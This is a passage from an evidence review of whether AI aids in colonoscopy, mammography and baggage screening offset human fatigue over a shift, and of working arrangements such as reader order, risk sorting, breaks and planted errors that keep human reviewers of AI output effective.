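Yet hurry explains very little of the fall. Among unaided withdrawals that lasted at least six minutes, detection still dropped from 17.5% to 7.1%. If short withdrawals had been no more common late in the half-day than early, late unaided detection would have been about 6% instead of 5.7%. The monitor may have helped in other ways, perhaps by keeping withdrawal speed even or by showing doctors how well they were doing. Feedback on performance reduced the decline among Mackworth's observers.

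The difference between the two kinds of software could also be due to chance. The early-to-late odds ratio for alerts is 2.1 times the one for the monitor, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.1. The Wuhan data justify testing the pace monitor again, but they don't establish that it protects against a decline better than alerts do.

### How far to trust the Wuhan result

Random assignment protects the comparison of AI with no AI at each time of day, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to early or late slots. Early patients were on average 1.6 years older, and 64% of them had come for screening, compared with 56% of late patients. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. They also recorded the time of day instead of how long each doctor had been working, so a procedure at noon could have been a doctor's first that day.

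Pooling the trials weakens the randomisation as well. The first trial contributed 56% of the unaided patients but 31% of the AI patients, and its six doctors had one to three years' experience. The four doctors in the second trial had each done more than 2,000 screening colonoscopies. Adjusting for experience helps but cannot fully correct for the different mix of doctors in the two groups. With so few doctors, one doctor's poor performance in the afternoons could also affect the results more than the published intervals allow for.

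The detection rate for late procedures without AI is the weakest part of the evidence. Doctors found adenomas in only 15 of 263 patients, and in none of the 54 whose procedures ended between 4 and 5 p.m. If they had found adenomas in ten more patients, the ratio of the late effect to the early one, calculated from the raw counts, would drop from 2.5 to 1.4, which chance could easily explain. The patients' average age of about 49 probably contributed to the low detection rates throughout.

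The results for polyps of all kinds also fit poorly with fatigue. Among patients with a polyp who were examined without AI, 33% of those seen early had an adenoma, compared with 18% of those seen late. A pathologist later examines the tissue to decide which growths are adenomas, so a doctor's tiredness should mainly affect how many growths she finds. AI multiplied the odds of finding any polyp by 1.53 early and 1.90 late, a ratio of 1.2 (interval 0.8 to 2.0). Tired doctors may miss adenomas more readily than other polyps, but chance is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern.

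Most of the extra benefit late in the half-day came from detecting adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. Their detection rate fell from 13.2% to 5.3% without AI but stayed at about 20% with it. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a review of the wider evidence by Lopez Dominici and Wallace (2026), also describes the gains from AI as most consistent for tiny growths and less so for advanced adenomas. Tiny adenomas are less likely to become cancer, so keeping their detection steady may prevent fewer cancers than the percentages suggest.

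### The opposite pattern in Montreal

At a Montreal hospital, doctors' adenoma detection rate fell over successive colonoscopies when they had AI alerts and stayed level when they did not. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies by their place in each doctor's daily list, which measures accumulated work better than time of day does. Without alerts, doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of patients in their first three procedures and 40.9% in their fourth to seventh. With alerts, the rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

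In later procedures, the alerts no longer helped, though doctors did no worse with them than without them. The researchers suggest that this was due to alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after seeing many of them. The students who supervised drones likewise accepted fewer recommendations as their session went on. But the Montreal researchers did not report how often doctors dismissed correct alerts. Their data also come from routine care, so doctors or patients may have differed between aided and unaided procedures, and those differences may have changed between early and late procedures.

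The same calculation as for Wuhan gives a ratio of about 0.6 for Montreal, with an approximate interval of 0.4 to 1.0. This is consistent with the Wuhan result for lesion alerts alone, which is what the Montreal hospital tested, but not with the result for all the Wuhan AI groups, which has an interval of 1.2 to 4.8. Neither hospital's data show that alerts alone keep detection steady.

### Smaller studies of colonoscopy

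Only one of these studies randomised both the time slot and the use of AI. *Influence of artificial intelligence on colonoscopy in different examination periods* (2021), a conference abstract, reports a trial that randomly assigned patients to the first or last hour of the morning, with or without AI. Two doctors of similar experience did all the procedures. With the AI and non-AI groups combined, they found adenomas in 23% of patients in the first hour and 18% in the last. AI raised detection by 0.5 percentage points in the first hour and 4.2 in the last. If the four groups were the same size, detection fell by about 7 points without AI and 3 points with it, so AI would have offset about half of the decline. The abstract doesn't give the number of patients, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is due to chance.

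In a trial in Riga, two doctors performed colonoscopies on 400 patients, who were randomised to have the procedure with or without AI. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis of Neoplasms by Colonoscopy* (Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues, 2023) reports each doctor's results separately. Combined, the detection rates without AI were about 24% in the morning and 18% in the afternoon, and the rates with AI were 32% and 29%. AI therefore added 3 percentage points more in the afternoon than in the morning, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points either way.

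| AI's effect on adenoma detection, in points | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (all AI groups) | +9.2 | +16.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | +10.5 | −1.0 |
| Vilkoite and colleagues | +8 | +11 |
| *Influence of artificial intelligence on colonoscopy in different examination periods* | +0.5 | +4.2 |

Three of the four studies suggest that AI helps more late in a shift, but the Riga trial is too small to provide much evidence, and the conference abstract gives no way to judge its precision. The disagreement between the two large studies therefore matters more than the number of studies on each side.

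*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) reports 303 colonoscopies, 163 of them with AI. Adenoma detection fell significantly over the day without AI (p = 0.015) and showed no significant trend with it (p = 0.65). As in Wuhan, these two results don't show that the trends differed. Overall detection was no higher with AI (39%) than without it (43%). If the steadier detection and the lack of overall improvement were both real, AI would have compensated for the decline over the day without augmenting detection overall.

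Lei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day*, found adenomas in 36% of morning patients and 35% of afternoon patients. This result often appears to support compensation, but all 484 patients had AI-aided procedures, so there was no unaided group for comparison. Detection might have been just as steady without AI. It was steady without AI in the large American study of 126 specialists and, judging by its title, in *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday including evening colonoscopy sessions*. The margin of error also allows for an afternoon fall of more than 9 points, larger than the unaided fall in Wuhan. Doctors averaged about 12 colonoscopies per half-day but used AI in only three or four of them, so the study provides little evidence about a full shift of AI-aided work.

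### Misses counted from recordings

A low detection rate can reflect either a tired doctor or healthier patients. *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at three Chinese centres that came closer to measuring misses, because experts reviewed recordings of the procedures and marked every polyp they could see. The trial randomised 1,293 patients to procedures with or without software that marked polyps and monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the scope. Doctors found 72% of those polyps without the software and 85% with it.

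| Time of day | Polyps missed without AI | Polyps missed with AI | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 a.m. | 30.7% | 20.0% | 10.7 |
| 10 a.m.–noon | 39.8% | 12.5% | 27.3 |
| Noon–2 p.m. | 31.8% | 10.6% | 21.2 |
| 2–4 p.m. | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8 |

The researchers describe late morning as the most tiring time for doctors and conclude that AI offset some of the misses due to fatigue. This fits the morning figures, in which unaided misses rose while aided misses fell. It does not fit the afternoon figures, because unaided doctors missed the fewest polyps between 2 and 4 p.m., when the software helped least. A lunch break could have restored their attention, but in Wuhan detection was worst around noon and again after 4 p.m. The percentages cover only about 1,500 of the 2,121 polyps in the trial, so the rest could change the pattern.

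The trial also offers a rare comparison with the software's own performance. The software marked 99% of the polyps that the experts could see, but it also marked something in every one of the 511 patients who had none. Doctors using the software found a smaller share of the polyps than it marked, but they raised no false alarms by the experts' count. In this case, the doctors contributed by rejecting the false marks, and a clinic could not have used the software's marks without that filtering.

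Even with the software on, doctors missed 152 polyps, almost all of which the software had marked. Changes in the miss rate with the software on therefore roughly reflect how often doctors overlooked or dismissed correct marks. If alert fatigue built up steadily, that rate should have risen from morning to afternoon. Instead, it fell from 20.0% to 10.6%, then rose to 16.4%. This does not support the explanation from Montreal, although the time of day is a poor measure of how many alerts a doctor has already seen.

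### When AI adds little at any hour

*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance in a Pragmatic Implementation Trial* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested a lesion detector at Stanford, where doctors had it for three months and used it in 97% of eligible procedures. The trial compared 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies from those months with 619 that the same doctors had done before. The detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% before it. After adjusting for changes at clinics without the software, the odds ratio for detection was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56. The paper reports results for the whole period and does not separate procedures done early in the day from those done late.

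One explanation they offer is that doctors who trust the software to guarantee a good examination may expose the bowel less carefully, perhaps without realising it. This would directly undermine compensation for fatigue. Although the software would mark more of what appears on screen, it can't mark parts of the bowel that the doctor hasn't exposed. If doctors relied on it more as they tired, aided detection could fall faster than unaided detection. This would explain the Montreal pattern as well as alert fatigue does, and neither study can distinguish the two explanations.

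The Stanford group also points out that doctors in randomised trials know when they are using the new technology and may try harder with it. In Wuhan, extra effort during AI procedures could have kept detection up late in the shift even if the software added less. That effort might fade in routine use.

Results from routine practice are also inconsistent about the average effect. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues write in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial of computer-aided polyp detection* that several trials in ordinary practice have failed to reproduce the gains from controlled trials. More recently, GI & Hepatology News reported higher detection with AI in the American health system for military veterans, in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A gain averaged over all procedures could come from a benefit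 that grows, shrinks or stays the same through the day.

### Cues during a long watch

Laboratory researchers can control both how long people keep watch and how reliable the machine is. In 2003, Hitchcock and colleagues had people monitor a simulated air traffic control display for 40 minutes and look for aircraft on a collision course. One group had no cues. The other groups received cues that a collision course was about to appear, which were right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, depending on the group.

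Detection stayed level in the group whose cues were always right and declined in the other groups. By the end, people with more reliable cues were doing better than those with less reliable cues or none. This fits the depletion account of the vigilance decrement, because people can rest between cues only if the cues are perfect, and otherwise have to keep watching.

The result supports the idea that AI can compensate for declining attention, but with perfectly reliable cues, which no screening software provides. Software that flagged every cancer and nothing else would leave the radiologist with nothing to find. When the cues were right 80% of the time, people's performance still declined. The cues also signaled when to look, while a mark on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look and may appear after she has already formed a view.

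### What is missing for radiology and baggage screening

The large field studies of radiologists and baggage screeners do not show whether the effect of AI help changes over a shift. The English, Norwegian and airport studies measured time on task but did not compare work with and without AI. The German mammography study made that comparison, but its main results are totals for each group, so they do not show whether radiologists accepted fewer correct alerts, or caught fewer of the software's misses, towards the end of a session.

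Part of the difficulty is that detecting a difference between two effects takes far more data than detecting one. Suppose unaided doctors' adenoma detection rate falls from 40% early in a shift to 35% late in it, but stays at 40% with AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 12,000 patients, divided equally among the four combinations of early or late and aided or unaided. The two largest studies that compared these combinations had fewer than 1,800 patients each.

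A benefit from AI would be much harder to detect in mammography. The estimated decline in England is from 7.1 to 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women. If AI removed all of it, a trial would need about 1.8 million readings to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. A test set with more cancers would need far fewer readings, but the higher prevalence would change how radiologists read.

Airports are better placed to run the test because they already use fake threats to measure screeners' hit rates. A trial could show half of the fake threats at the start of a session and half after 30 minutes, with AI help for half of each group. About 1,800 fake threats would be enough to detect whether AI removed the fall in hit rate from 94% to 87% that Meuter and Lacherez found when bags came quickly. Differences between screeners would raise the number needed, but Latscha and colleagues had over 640,000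 test images. The trial would also have to record false alarms, because otherwise screeners who rejected more bags late in the session would appear not to have declined.

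## Arrangements meant to keep the human reviewer useful

Few employers can wait for trials that large, so they choose working arrangements based on indirect evidence. Most are meant to keep the argument's fourth premise true, that the AI's presence does not reduce what the human contributes. Others relieve the reviewer of some tiring work or change which cases she sees.

### Who judges first

A hospital can have the radiologist reach her own conclusion before she sees the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people agreed with an AI more readily when they saw its decision before forming their own. A radiologist who judges first should repeat fewer of the AI's errors.

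Breast screening studies have followed this principle to different degrees. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists never saw the AI's results while reading. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, an alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a suspicious examination normal, but radiologists could see from the start which examinations the software had tagged as normal. MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, followed the principle less closely. Its radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 throughout, but read each examination once before looking at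 the marks on suspicious areas.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested the opposite arrangement. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with the AI's score and marks on the screen from the start. The d′ values below come from the usual formula.

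| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 |

The radiologists' results moved closer to the AI's on both measures. With its help, they found 16 cancers they had missed the first time, but missed 39 they had previously found. Some of these changes would have happened on any second reading. The result is augmentation but not complementarity when measured by d′, because the radiologists separated cancers from healthy tissue less well with the AI than the AI did alone.

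The reasoning for having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is stronger than the evidence for it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had no group that judged first, so their study cannot show that a different order would have helped reviewers catch any of the 39 cancers. Boskemper and colleagues varied when an aid gave its answer in simulated baggage screening, and performance barely changed.

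PRAIM provides weak evidence that showing information in advance does some harm. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. Where neither radiologist used the viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. The ratio of these rates is 0.55 (interval about 0.3 to 1.0). The tag may have lowered the detection rate, but radiologists chose which examinations to read in which viewer, so the two groups of women may have differed.

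Having radiologists judge first adds little time when alerts are rare. Examinations that set off PRAIM's alert took a median of 99 seconds. Even if the alert caused the whole difference from the usual 30 seconds, 2,233 alerts would have added roughly 43 hours of work to the screening of 260,739 women. But a radiologist who knows that an alert will follow if she misses something may still rely on the software and search less carefully.

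### Sorting the examinations by risk

MASAI's main change was to use an AI risk score to set how many radiologists read each examination. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every examination. In the trial's AI group, two read those with a risk score of 10, and one read the rest. This sorting gives radiologists fewer cases to read. If human detection falls with time on task, as the first premise holds, the lighter workload helps only if the programme shortens their sessions. If it employs fewer radiologists instead, each one may read for as long as before.

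*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

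| | AI group | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more detected cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. A lower threshold cannot explain the extra detections, because it would also have increased false alarms.

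The benefit looks smaller once cancers that appeared after screening are counted. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening found them, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began and sometimes never do.

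Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", a stronger claim than the data support. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI group's true rate could be from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. That is still a strong result for a programme short of radiologists, because the AI group needed little more than half the readings.

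PRAIM supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, which raised the difference in detection from 8% to 18%. They had no results yet for interval cancers.

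Neither study measured the AI working alone, so neither can test for complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer because it did measure this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, though it may also have increased the number of false alarms.

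MASAI's design also allowed a test for compensation, but the trial was too small. Before each reading session, radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read from the AI group or the other one. This in effect randomised whole sessions, so early and late cases could be compared fairly between the two kinds of session. But detecting an effect the size of the English decline would take about 1.8 million readings, and the trial had about 171,000.

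### How sorting changes what the reader sees

After sorting, the radiologist reads lists in which cancer is far more or far less common than in the population. Lång and colleagues reported the split for the trial's first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | two |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | one |
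| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | one |

A radiologist will see about seven cancers in 100 examinations with a risk score of 10, but only about one in 1,000 examinations from the list with lower scores. People are less likely to report a target when targets are rare, and Lång and colleagues meant to exploit this. They expected radiologists who knew the scores to be less willing to recall women with low scores, which would reduce false alarms, and more willing to recall women with high scores, which would reduce missed cancers.

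The recalls fit that plan. Radiologists recalled 14% of women with a score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 1.2% of the other women, and 8% of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists also didn't simply obey the software. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

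Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a much larger shift with a list in which half the women had cancer. Their radiologists, reading without AI, had a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 33%. The radiologists who had originally screened the same women, when cancer was rare, had rates of 61% and 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to a threshold that moved as readers noticed how many cancers there were. That can't be the whole explanation, because d′ also dropped, from 2.4 to 1.3. The original radiologists had more information, including the women's symptoms and biopsy history.

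The drawback of sorting is that cancers the AI rates as harmless go onto the low-risk list, where a single reader has good reason to expect nothing. The fourth premise is weakest here, and a high overall hit rate can hide that weakness. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would have spent about 100 hours reading examinations scored 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, compared with about half an hour for those scored 10.

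A programme might reasonably stop reading the lowest-risk examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody in PRAIM had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. But a programme that did this would have no human check on what the software clears. New X-ray equipment seems to have raised the scores given by Google's software in London. If new equipment instead lowered the scores, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

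### Handing cases to the AI as the human tires

MASAI's sorting rule stays the same throughout the day, but the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026 changes during a session to account for the decline in human detection with time on task. This method does not rely on the fifth premise, because only one member of the human–AI team judges each case, leaving no judgements to combine.

The method depends on a fatigue curve, which gives the expert's accuracy after she has judged n cases. Accuracy first rises as she warms up:

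accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²

After n_peak cases it falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_mid is the point where she has lost half of what she will lose, and k sets how abrupt the loss is. In one of the researchers' examples, the start is 90%, the peak 100%, the floor 70% and k is 0.1. For a session of 100 cases, n_peak is 5 and n_mid is 37.5, which gives these values.

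| Cases the expert has judged | 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 73% | 70% |

The software tracks n, the number of cases the expert has judged. Each case she takes makes her slightly worse at later ones, so Zhang and colleagues train their system by trial and error to save her for the cases where she adds most, within upper and lower limits on her share of the work. A simpler rule would ignore this effect and give her every case on which her current accuracy beat the AI's. Under that rule, she would take cases on which the AI had an 80% chance of being right until she had judged about 44 cases in total.

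The counting rule assumes that cases handled by the AI do not reduce the human's attention. That is plausible if she can leave the screen, but it may be wrong if she has to wait there for the next hard case, since people supervising a simplified autopilot responded more slowly after long gaps. The model also assumes that attention does not recover until the next day, so it cannot be used to test whether a short break would help as much as handing cases to the AI.

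The way the tests simulate experts also favours the method. A simulated expert who is 83% accurate has an 83% chance of being right on every image, easy or hard, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Real experts do worse on hard images, which the system tends to send them, and the AI also gets some of those images wrong.

The curve is also steeper than the decline researchers have measured in screening. In the example, it drops 27 percentage points between the fifth case and the 60th. The estimated hit rate of English mammogram readers fell by about 6 points over 200 cases, and most of that probably came from a stricter threshold, which the model does not include. As part of their support for the idea of fatigue in radiology, Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, but some English readers read more than that in a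 session. A hospital that used such a steep curve would take cases away from people who could still judge them well, and late in the session the AI would decide most cases with nobody to catch its errors.

### Keeping people in practice

Reviewers who never do the task themselves may check less and eventually lose skill. One remedy is to hand the work back to them from time to time. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. All the participants missed most of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had not monitored by hand.

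This is direct evidence for the fourth premise, because it shows that a person's checking can recover while the machine stays in use. But it comes from one simulator and covers less than an hour after the manual period. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors already did some procedures without AI, yet they found fewer adenomas in those procedures than before they had AI. If the AI caused that decline, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

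If a breast screening programme like MASAI's went back to using two radiologists and no AI for a tenth of its women, it would find about 14 fewer cancers and need about 9,000 more readings per 100,000 women screened. It could avoid most of this by running the AI but hiding the results until the radiologist had decided, as ScreenTrustCAD did for every case.

Training can include failures too. In their 2008 study of complacency, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also let some of their 24 participants experience the diagnostic aid giving wrong advice during training. These participants later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis than those who had only been told that the aid could fail. The sample was small, and the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. A reviewer who then sees no failures for six months may gradually go back to trusting the machine.

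### Breaks, interruptions and monitors

Breaks directly counter the decline in attention. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, and the field data suggest that performance declines little among professionals who choose their own breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. This is a reasonable inference from older research, but it has not been established as a finding about agents. Rotation is easier in baggage screening, where each bag is a separate case, than in reviewing an agent's long task, where a new reviewer has to work out what the agent has already done.

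Breaks have a drawback in medicine besides the lost time. Mammogram readers in England recall more women after each break, so more frequent breaks would probably lead to more false alarms and perhaps a few more cancers being found.

Someone who can't leave her post may benefit from a brief interruption. In a study by Mishler and Chen, general-knowledge questions helped students who were watching an automated drive. Mishler and Chen also review earlier attempts. Truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a short voice exchange every 15 minutes. Air traffic monitors showed no decline when they had to click on each aircraft as it entered their airspace. But in experiments by Helton and Russell, people's performance declined faster when they had to hold words or positions in memory while they watched. Mishler and Chen conclude that extra tasks help when they are occasional and don't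 compete with the watching, but do harm when they are continuous and burden memory.

Software can make reviewers stop and think before they approve an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that developers add friction at important points, so that a person cannot approve an action without engaging with it. Friction at every step would worsen approval fatigue, so someone has to decide which steps need it.

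Machines can also monitor the reviewer. The pace monitor in the Wuhan colonoscopy trials reminded doctors of areas they might have skipped, and an eye tracker could do the same for mammograms by showing the radiologist which regions she had not looked at. This would help when she never looks at the lesion, but not when she looks at it without noticing it or judges it harmless.

Monitors that measure only sleepiness can mislead. Mishler and Chen cite a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues, in which drivers of automated cars were less likely to look drowsy if they read or watched videos than if they supervised the car. A camera that counted yawns and eye closures would have rated the drivers who weren't watching the road as more alert. Every monitor also gives false alarms, which add to the warnings that people learn to ignore.

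### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and stay aware of their own tendency towards automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, which normally include medical devices.

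Rules that require awareness demand little of human overseers. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people who saw a warning beside the kinds of review that the AI often got wrong were not significantly more accurate on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether they realistically can. An employer can find out only by measuring how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

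### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Measuring a catch rate takes more cases than most employers would guess. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors in one period and 50% in the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs this many errors in each period:

errors ≈ 7.85 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

If the AI makes one error in 500 cases, it takes 45,000 cases to collect 90 errors. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would need nine years to read that many for each period. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would require about four times as many errors. In screening, the employer would also have to wait up to two years for the missed cancers to become apparent.

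Planting errors lets an employer find out sooner whether a reviewer is catching them, because the employer already knows the right answers. Airports do this with fake weapons and bombs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that it can work in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine reading of 14 radiologists, under invented names and identity numbers. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same images in a test, and all six found the same seven of those 15, so the missed lesions were often plain enough to see. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits, though they found it laborious to set up.

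Planted cases test whether a reviewer catches the AI's mistakes only if the AI got those cases wrong. A cancer that the software marks would test only whether the radiologist accepts a correct alert. Old mammograms would be suitable if the software cleared them and experts can see a cancer in retrospect. If these cancers are easier to spot than the ones the AI typically misses, the measured catch rate will be too high.

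Planting errors reduces the number of cases needed to measure the catch rate, but it also tends to raise that rate, because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common. Evans and colleagues raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and thought the change was too small to affect how the radiologists read. An employer who tripled the error rate by adding two planted errors to every 500 cases would collect 90 planted errors in 22,500 cases. A group of 16 radiologists, each reading 5,000 examinations a year, would read that many in less than four months. To find out whether the catch rate falls with time on task, the group could plant 90 errors early in sessions and 90 late, which would take about seven months.

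The higher error rate may be useful because it gives reviewers something to find. Feedback like that given to airport screeners should also help, but hospitals would have to build it in. In the study by Evans and colleagues, only radiologists who tried to report an abnormality learned that the case had been planted, so those who missed a cancer never found out.
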